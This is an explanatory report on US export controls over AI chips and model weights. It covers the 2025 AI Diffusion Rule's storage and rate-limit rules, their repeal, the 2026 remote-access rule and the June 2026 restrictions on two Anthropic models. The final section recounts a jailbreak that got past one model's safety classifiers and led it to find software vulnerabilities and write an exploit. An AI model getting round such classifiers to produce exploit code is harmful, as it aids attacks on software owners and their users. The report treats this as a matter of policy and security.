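Even a government that accepted the American claim would have struggled to apply it, because it is hard to tell which chips trained a model. Investigators can take a chip apart to see who made its components, as the Canadian firm TechInsights did in October 2024 when it found a TSMC component in a Huawei Ascend processor. But a weights file contains only numbers and perhaps some labels that the developer can edit. Different chips round their arithmetic slightly differently, so the same training run would give slightly different weights on each, but an investigator would need the developer's code and data, and months of computing time, to make the comparison. Later fine-tuning or quantisation would make the differences harder to detect.

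The evidence would have to come from purchase orders, cloud bills, electricity use, or employee testimony, not from the file itself. BIS would also have needed to show that training reached 10^26 operations. A recipient is in a worse position than BIS. If the Abu Dhabi company offers the Brazilian bank a model and says it was trained on unlisted chips, the bank cannot check this, yet it could be liable if it passes the file on.

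In early 2025 BIS could have argued that a sufficiently capable closed model had probably been trained on chips that relied at least partly on American technology, because hardly anyone could train a model of that size without them. This inference becomes less reliable as Chinese chips improve, and the dispute shifts to which machines a factory in China used to make the chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids this problem because it applies to the computing power that a data centre supplies and requires no proof of where any file came from.

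## Where could controlled weights be kept, and what counted as delivering them?

An investigator can't tell a model's origin from its weights, but every copy is stored on a machine in a building that someone owns. BIS set conditions on the buildings where controlled weights could be kept. It also had to decide which acts counted as delivering a model to a foreign party, because a developer can let a customer abroad use a model without sending the file.

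### Which buildings qualified

The French bank could receive a covered model without a licence under the exception for companies from AI Authorization countries (AIA), but only if it kept the model in a facility that met three sets of US security requirements. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which AGORA reproduces, set out these requirements. BIS wrote the supplement for validated end users, the data centre owners it had approved in advance, and also applied these three paragraphs to model weights.

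Paragraph 8 let validated end users keep covered weights in an AI Authorization country. They could also keep them elsewhere, except in Macau or the embargoed countries of Group D:5, if the facility met the requirements of the same three paragraphs and its owner or operator had its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an AI Authorization country.

Eligibility for AIA depends on who receives the weights, not on who owns the building, so the French bank could have rented a room in an Indian-owned data centre in Bengaluru if the site met the standards. A validated end user, however, could have used that room only if a company from a listed country operated the facility.

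BIS set these conditions for copies that went abroad. A copy in London would have needed guards and a yearly audit. An American developer that was not a validated end user could have kept the original in San Francisco under whatever security it liked, because storing a file in the United States is not an export.

No facility ever had to meet the standards. The licence requirement was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 365 days from publication to comply with the three paragraphs, a deadline that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives as 15 January 2026. It seems that in the eight months between those dates, a developer could have used the exception to send weights to a facility that did not yet meet the standards.

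### Guards, audits and staff checks

Paragraph 14 set the general level of security by requiring compliance with NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, at the FedRAMP High level. FedRAMP is the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, and High is its strictest level, for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. BIS added nine controls from the same catalogue, including continuous guards and tests in which people try to break into the building. Server rooms could not have windows. The site also needed either a round-the-clock roving patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

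An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year, and BIS could ask for the certificate. The assessor needed recognition from the FedRAMP office and previous experience certifying a FedRAMP High cloud provider. A bank in Paris that wanted to keep the weights on its own premises would therefore have needed an assessor recognized by the U.S. government.

BIS told operators to rate weights "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The first two fit its worry about theft and tampering. Availability fits less well, because operators usually achieve it by keeping backups at a second site, and every backup is another copy to guard.

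Paragraph 18 required the operator to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and to run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse what they could reach. The operator also had to check anyone allowed in unescorted against US sanctions lists, and exclude those who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Read literally, this excludes even a former city librarian from Shanghai. Someone who had worked for a private company headquartered in such a country needed further vetting but could still get the job. These checks depend on a person's employment history, whereas the deemed export rule depends on citizenship or permanent residency.

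### The six-month rule

Paragraph 15, on computer security, required the operator to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. This ruled out ordinary cloud storage, where many customers' files share the same disks.

The operator also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. It had to work out how fast each one needed to send out data, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could offer access only through a "narrow, well-defined API", meaning a connection that accepts a few fixed kinds of request, such as a question for the model. The operator had to secure that API against attempts to extract the model.

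The rate that separates the two groups follows from the size of the file. For the example of 2.8 terabytes, with eight bits to a byte and about 182.5 days in six months:

rate = (2.8 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ (182.5 × 86,400) ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bits per second

This is 1.4 megabits per second, less than it typically takes to stream a film at home. An operator could give engineers a general-purpose connection to the machines if it capped the outflow below that rate. Any faster connection had to be limited to a narrow API.

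A popular chatbot exceeds the limit of 1.4 megabits per second on text alone. A token of English is about four characters, or 32 bits, so an answer generated at 50 tokens per second uses about 1,600 bits per second. About 900 simultaneous answers reach the limit, ignoring network overhead. Few providers would have had trouble with this rule, because they already offer their models through narrow APIs, and BIS named inference as an example of an acceptable one. The rule would have changed more for file shares, backup links and engineers' remote logins, which someone could use to copy the weights file directly.

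The limit depends on the precision at which the weights are stored. At 4 bits per parameter, the limit for the same model halves to 0.7 megabits per second. BIS did not say whether an operator should base the limit on the stored file's size or on the smallest size to which a thief could compress it.

BIS also applied the test to each interface separately. Ten connections that each send 1 megabit per second would all pass, but together they could carry 2.8 terabytes out in 26 days. A careful auditor would have added them up. BIS did not define "interface", but presumably meant only connections that lead out of the secured machines. A data centre has to load a model from disk onto chips to run it, and this takes minutes, thousands of times faster than the limit would allow.

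### Sending the file

These conditions applied only once someone had exported the weights, so a developer first needed to know which acts count as exports.

Sending the weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, whether they are uploaded or carried on a disk in a suitcase. The transfer counts even if the sender and recipient are the same company. If the weights pass through a server in Frankfurt on their way to Tokyo, BIS treats the transfer as an export to Japan, not Germany.

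Moving the file within one foreign country may not have counted as a delivery. If the French bank had moved its copy from an audited data centre in Paris to an ordinary office nearby, there would have been no new export, reexport or transfer, because the end user and end use stayed the same. The bank could still have violated the rules, because the exception required the weights to stay in a qualifying facility.

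The exclusion for space launches could matter more in future. Under § 734.18, launching any item into space is not an export, and BIS did not say how its storage conditions would apply to a data centre in orbit.

### Loading it on a rented server abroad

An American developer that uploads weights to a rented server in Dublin has also exported them. Export Law Blog, a site about US export rules, wrote in the early years of cloud computing that a US company that stores controlled technology on a foreign cloud has made an export.

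BIS (2009) told a cloud provider that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter when a customer sent data abroad, because the customer got the main benefit from doing so.

BIS concluded in the letter that the customers could not be exporters either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States and the customers were abroad. It did not say who the exporter was. The exporter is clear when an American developer rents a server in Dublin, because the developer is in the United States and decides where the file goes. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, warned clients that BIS's opinions put the burden of compliance on the user of a cloud service and covered only a few situations. In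 2025, BIS shifted some of that burden back to providers with its red flag for those that help foreign-owned companies train covered models.

The developer in Dublin could have used AIA for covered weights, because its headquarters are in the United States. Finding a suitable server would have been harder, because paragraph 15 required dedicated storage, and the developer would have had to rent whole machines in an audited building.

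### Storing an encrypted copy in a foreign cloud

If the developer encrypts the file first, it may not have exported anything. BIS created this carve-out in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, a final rule of June 2016 that updated its treatment of electronic storage and cloud computing. The current text, BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, covers sending, taking or storing technology or software on four conditions:

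- The material is not classified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. It must stay encrypted all the way between the sender and the intended recipient, who may be the same person, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or a successor, with proper management of the keys, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country in Group D:5. Data that merely crosses such a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

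BIS classed weights as technology and did not amend this section in the AI Diffusion Rule, so a developer could have kept an encrypted backup of a covered model with an ordinary cloud company in Nairobi or Bengaluru without a licence, a licence exception or a security audit. Validated end users had less freedom because paragraph 8 limited where they could "store or transfer" weights and made no allowance for encryption.

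The export controls then apply to the key. Under § 734.19, a person who hands over "access information" knowing that the result will be an unauthorised release needs the same permission as for the technology itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that access information can be a password, a decryption key or even the location of a file. A developer could move 2.8 terabytes of encrypted weights to Nairobi without exporting anything, and then export the whole model by emailing someone there the key, which is often 32 bytes long.

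The carve-out is easy to lose because many cloud services encrypt their customers' files but hold the keys themselves, which makes the provider a third party that can decrypt them. Encryption let developers store covered models abroad freely but not operate them there, because chips need the unencrypted weights to run a model. A server in Nairobi must decrypt the weights before it can answer questions, and at that point someone has put a usable copy in Kenya.

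This treatment makes sense if the purpose is to keep unauthorized people from getting usable weights, because a well-encrypted file is useless without its key. But it means an inspector learns little from knowing which country the file is stored in and has to find out who holds the key.

### Letting a foreign engineer open the file

Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology to a foreign person in an American office can count as exporting it to a foreign country. A release can be an inspection that reveals the technology to that person, or a spoken or written exchange. Giving a foreign engineer permission to open a folder is not a release if the engineer never looks, and § 734.18 expressly excludes access to a properly encrypted file.

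It is less clear how much an engineer has to see for it to count as a release. A viewer learns practically nothing from a screen showing a thousand of a model's 2.8 trillion weights, but ECCN 4E091 covers a model's parameters without setting a minimum share. The definition of release suits a technical drawing, which a trained person can understand and remember, much better than a file of weights, which is useful only when copied whole.

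BIS avoided most of this difficulty in 2025 by exempting the permanent regular employees of companies from AI Authorization countries. The definition King & Spalding quotes covers people employed for at least a year. It also covers long-term contract workers who work full time and only for the company, under its direction, and have signed a confidentiality agreement.

The exemption covered deemed exports and deemed reexports, not actual ones. If an Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian developer flew home to Bengaluru and downloaded the weights to a laptop, the weights would have left the United States and the employee exemption would not apply. AIA covered American companies' own copies abroad, but it required a facility with guards and a yearly audit, so it would not cover a laptop in the engineer's flat.

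In a 2011 opinion summarised by Latham & Watkins, BIS decided that a cloud provider needs no deemed export licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter. The opinion doesn't settle whether the customer has released the data to those employees, and Latham & Watkins note that the BIS opinions concern providers and depend on their facts. A developer with unencrypted weights on a rented machine would have been unwise to rely on the 2011 opinion. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), another law firm, found no formal guidance on cloud computing from any of the other main US export agencies.

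### Answering a foreign user's queries

When someone in Bengaluru queries a model in Texas, the weights stay in Texas. BIS considered a similar case before large language models were in wide use, when a company asked about online stores where customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS replied that "there is no export of software" in this arrangement. The user sends data to be processed and gets the results back. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even for a foreign government agency that would have needed one to download the same program.

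Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view. A foreign user who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server can do everything that a user with an installed copy can do, perhaps with a slight delay. The criticism is stronger for a language model, because very few customers could run a 2.8-terabyte model on their own machines, so most are buying access to it. But the remote user can't copy the program, alter it or keep it after the seller closes the account, and BIS's case for controlling weights relied heavily on the possibility that someone who had them could do those things.

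The 2014 opinion does not quite settle the matter for weights, because BIS added that "there may be export of technology" in such an arrangement and later classed weights as technology. The better reading is that a query does not export the weights, because the provider sends none of them to the user. But the answer itself could be an export. If a model on an American server gives a foreign user controlled instructions for making a turbine blade, the text may need a licence whether or not the model is controlled.

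In 2025, BIS did not restrict queries. Paragraph 7 of the supplement provides that API access to AI models and the rental of infrastructure for inference "are not prohibited" for validated end users. BIS added that it would prohibit them only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. This was a sensible promise to make to allies. If BIS had restricted queries only at data centres abroad, a customer in Bengaluru could have switched from a server in Paris to one in Texas, and the French operator would have lost the business with no gain in security.

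Paragraph 15 lists fine-tuning as well as inference as something a narrow API might offer. The Indian company could therefore have adapted a covered model to its own data and used the result every day, as long as the adapted weights stayed on the provider's machines. If the company had instead rented the machines and had full control of them, with the developer's weights loaded in readable form, it could have copied the weights. BIS would probably have treated that arrangement as giving the company the weights.

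An older restriction still applied to providers. BIS pointed out in its 2009 letter that § 744.6 covers services as well as goods. An American needed a licence for work that they knew would directly help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A provider would have had to stop if it saw a customer using its model to design a nerve agent, but it was not in breach if it had not noticed.

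### What an inspector could check

An outsider could verify the storage conditions more easily than any other part of the control. An auditor could count guards, read access logs, test a rate limit and compare the staff list with the sanctions lists without knowing which chips trained the model or how many operations the training took. If something went wrong, BIS would have known where the weights were stored and which company to hold responsible.

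BIS would first have had to find out where the weights were stored. Because AIA required no notice to BIS, officials would have had to ask developers for their records. Validated end users had to report twice a year, but the inventory BIS required for each facility covered chips, not models. To visit a building in Paris, BIS officials would also have needed French cooperation, since § 734.11 commits them to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. An audit can show how well a company guards the copies it has declared, but it can't rule out other copies.

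Even perfectly secure storage would not have stopped the Indian company from asking the model anything the French bank could ask. Several of the dangers BIS cited, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, can come from the model's answers alone. BIS left it to providers to prevent this. They can refuse a request, record it and close the account, but these controls don't work on someone who has their own copy of the weights. The 2025 rule required operators to log usage. Validated end users approved country by country also had to send BIS a list of their current customers twice a year, but the rule did not require routine reports of what those customers asked.

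BIS may also have doubted it had the power to do more. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, argued that existing law did not let BIS require licences for remote use of chips. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would cover a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary found that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That definition is broad enough to include a model on a server. In June 2026, without waiting for the Senate to act, the Commerce Department restricted access to two named models as well as copies of them.

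## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what governs training now?

BIS made the AI Diffusion Rule effective on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it two days later. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The public had until the same day to comment, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime.

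### Eighteen months on the books

A press release can't amend the Code of Federal Regulations, so ECCN 4E091 and its worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026. A developer that sold a covered model to the company in Bengaluru during those 18 months without a licence would have broken a written rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not said whether it would abandon the weight control or bring it back in another form.

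The delay caused more trouble for chips. In January 2025 BIS had replaced its licence requirements for chips going to particular groups of countries with a worldwide requirement, which it later said it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes disagreement over whether Chinese firms had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the controls.

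BIS settled the matter in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that it published and put into effect on 19 November 2026. "Interim final" means that the rule is already in force while BIS takes comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027.

The new rule removed ECCN 4E091. The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists other deletions, including § 734.9(l), which extended US jurisdiction to models trained abroad. It also lists the legal definition of model weights, the AIA licence exception, and red flag 28, which warned cloud providers about foreign-owned customers.

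BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, as Morrison Foerster point out. One is a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips. The other, which matters more here, is the worldwide reach of § 734.9(h), the foreign direct product rule for chips.

US-origin weights are probably still subject to the EAR, but without an entry for them on the control list, the developer would normally need a licence only to export them to an embargoed country, to a blacklisted recipient or for a forbidden use such as weapons design. BIS can also restrict a particular model by letter, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

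### The case against the rule

The administration said the 2025 rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Most of the public argument was about chips. The rule limited each country that was neither a close partner nor under an arms embargo to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Critics argued that buyers in countries that reached their limit would turn to other suppliers, who would use the income to catch up. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission objected that it restricted chip sales to only some EU members. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the quantity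 limits but keep the security standards for data centres.

These objections apply only partly to weights. A Polish company faced second-tier treatment, but it could still use a covered model over the internet, and few companies wanted their own copy. The burden on developers was also fairly light, since the main expense was the audited building.

Some critics, such as the researcher Christopher Kanan, did address the weight control. Gayed, writing after the repeal, calls the attempt to police weights on servers around the world "central-planning overreach" and says it drove allied governments towards non-American hardware. Fear of chip quotas would explain such a shift better, but the argument has some merit, because section 734.9(l) gave a developer in Abu Dhabi a reason to prefer non-American chips. That reason would have mattered only to the few firms planning to train closed models with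 more than 10^26 operations.

### The case for it

Steptoe notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule. Anthropic was one, and it asked BIS to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle group of countries could get without a licence.

Supporters of the quotas argued that export controls on chips for China do little if a dealer in a third country can buy the same chips freely and smuggle them in. BIS has few inspectors abroad, but a quota limits how many chips can be smuggled even when nobody detects it. Supporters also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and partner countries, where governments could see who was using them.

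Later events have supported the worry about third countries. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. All five were under the 2025 quotas. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. These events are a good argument for watching particular countries, but a weaker one for a quota on Portugal or Switzerland.

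The defence of the weight controls was that, without them, a buyer denied advanced chips could still obtain a model trained on those chips. The controls would have placed little burden on most companies because the rule exempted published models and remote use. This defence is weakest on theft, since a licence requirement does not stop a thief and the storage standards did not generally cover original weights kept in the United States.

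### The guidance of May 2025

BIS issued three guidance documents when it announced the withdrawal. They interpreted existing regulations and did not replace the weight control.

One document warned companies about advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend series. BIS said the design or production of these chips had probably broken US export rules, so a company anywhere in the world that used them risked breaking the rules too. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do. Another document listed eleven warning signs of chip smuggling, such as a customer who had never bought such chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them.

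In the third, BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train models for companies based in China or another Group D:5 country. Americans who provided services for such training might need one too. BIS based this on older controls on military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction.

Morrison Foerster read the training guidance as a two-step test. A supplier first asks whether the training is for a customer based in one of these countries. If it is, that is a red flag, and the supplier must find out whether the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons. Declining to ask would not protect the supplier. A Chinese company training an ordinary shopping assistant in Malaysia could in principle still pass. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for helping to train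 dangerous models even if the company had broken no rule.

BIS addressed remote access again in January 2026, when it eased its policy on some chip sales to China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the text filed with the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers.

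### A licence for the data centre

The November 2026 rule turned this concern into a binding requirement. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that an associate of Huang's reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. According to BIS's press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

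Under Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the rule's main provisions do not mention "AI chips". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, but the rule uses it only as a new name for AI. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same Nvidia chip that BIS called an AI chip a year earlier.

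The central provision, a new § 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", and its main targets are in places such as Malaysia, although Johnson places the data centres in the embargoed countries.

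The licence requirement can also arise after the chips are installed. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, buys 2,000 chips to serve Malaysian banks and a year later rents them to a company from Shenzhen. The chips have not moved, but the new end use makes this an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. An operator that was already serving such customers before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions".

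This approach let BIS avoid overturning its earlier opinions. In 2009 it decided that renting out computing power is not an export, and Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows that position without entirely reversing it. The rental still isn't an export, but BIS controls the chips based on what their owner does with them. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of existing controls, though Morrison Foerster consider some of its claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

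Section 744.24 therefore seems not to cover chips that have never left the United States. If the Shenzhen company rents a cluster in Texas, nobody has exported, reexported or transferred the hardware abroad. The May 2025 guidance might still apply to the American provider, but only if the model had a military-intelligence or weapons use.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone. Chips running such a system can later be used to train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

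The separate licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore receive chips without the licence that a French competitor there needs. BIS also said it would consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

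### How much computing power is 12,000,000?

A data centre supplies a "significant" volume if it gives these customers access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The control list defines TPP for a chip as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count separately. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000.

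The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. The B200s would fit in fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

For frontier training, 760 H100s is very little. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for the 2025 weight control. But they could run a finished model for many users. At a tenth of their peak speed, they could serve Kimi K3 to about 7,000 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each. BIS says it wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them, which may be why it set the figure so low.

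A low figure also makes it harder to split a training run among many sites. BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit. A customer could still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected operators, but would struggle to train one large model on them without linking the sites.

### From the model to the customer

In 2025 the United States claimed authority over trained model weights, but under § 744.24 it now claims authority over the chips used for training. Whether a licence is needed depends on who uses the chips. The section does not cover the model once training is finished.

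Of the companies in the earlier examples, the one in Lyon can now send its closed model to Tokyo without US permission, and the one in Abu Dhabi can copy its model to Cairo. An American developer can sell a copy of its model to the company in Bengaluru, a sale that would once have faced a presumption of denial. The company in Shenzhen, however, now depends on a licence whenever it rents a large number of advanced chips in Malaysia, even to train a model that it intends to publish.

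A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could train a closed model on the chips in Johor and later sell a copy to a company in Shenzhen. If it trained the model under a contract with the Shenzhen company, the data centre was probably supplying computing power "for" a Chinese company, and § 744.24 would apply. If it trained the model for its own business and found the buyer afterwards, the section does not seem to cover the sale, although the 2025 rule would have required a licence for it.

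BIS gained a better chance of finding out whether someone has broken the rule. A data centre has an address, an electricity bill and a list of customers, and its operator can cut off a customer that turns out to be Chinese-owned. The hard part now is establishing who owns the customer, because a Shenzhen company can rent through a reseller or a newly formed firm in Singapore. BIS requires operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a small operator in Johor may be unable or unwilling to trace a chain of holding companies.

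John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). The House had already passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which could also cover the cluster in Texas. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act of 2024, lapsed this way. It would have given BIS explicit power over exports of AI systems.

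## What happened when the US restricted two named models in June 2026?

The Commerce Department acted before Congress had given it explicit power over AI systems. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either of its two newest models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which covers exports and deemed exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, American or foreign.

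### A release and a bypass

Anthropic had released the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A weaker model answers those requests instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

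Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way past the classifiers. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An administration official gave Axios a similar account and added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

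The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, a Chinese intelligence agency would have gained nothing from this particular technique. But Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, and its tests provide little evidence about that danger.

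Lutnick's letter did not discuss any of this. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), it cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and it took effect immediately. The company said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

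### The letters of 26 and 30 June

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the named organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

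OpenAI announced the same day that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government therefore got a similar result from a second developer without requiring a licence.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but mistakenly flagged ordinary coding requests more often. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

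The licence requirement had lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department relaxed it and then ended it by letter, not by granting licences.

### The legal basis

The letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified items. BIS does not have to publish such letters or invite comment on them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule. But the department had not previously used one so broadly.

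*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use, or with military-intelligence users, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

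The department did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the unenforced 2025 entry for model weights. That entry would have been little help, because Anthropic's customers never received the weights.

### Is answering a query an export?

Both grounds apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so the order could stop a customer in Toronto from using Fable 5 only if answering that customer's questions counted as exporting the model. The sentence Bloomberg quotes refers to exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention queries. But the department evidently meant to include queries, because Lutnick's second letter permits partners "to access" Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

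This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which it treated the use of a program on someone else's server as a service. Mayer Brown points out that BIS still had all three on its website. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreign users inside the United States. The department could restrict them only if their access counted as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because a brief look may not reveal the technology. Someone who prompts Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. The essay adds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer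 can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Defenders of the order can argue that export law has never been limited to physical goods. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for a fast suspension, in which officials stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This is sensible if there is a deemed export to stop, but it does not establish that there is one.

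The government could also argue that access gradually gives away a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. That would be a better reason to limit bulk querying than to stop a lawyer in Toronto from asking one question.

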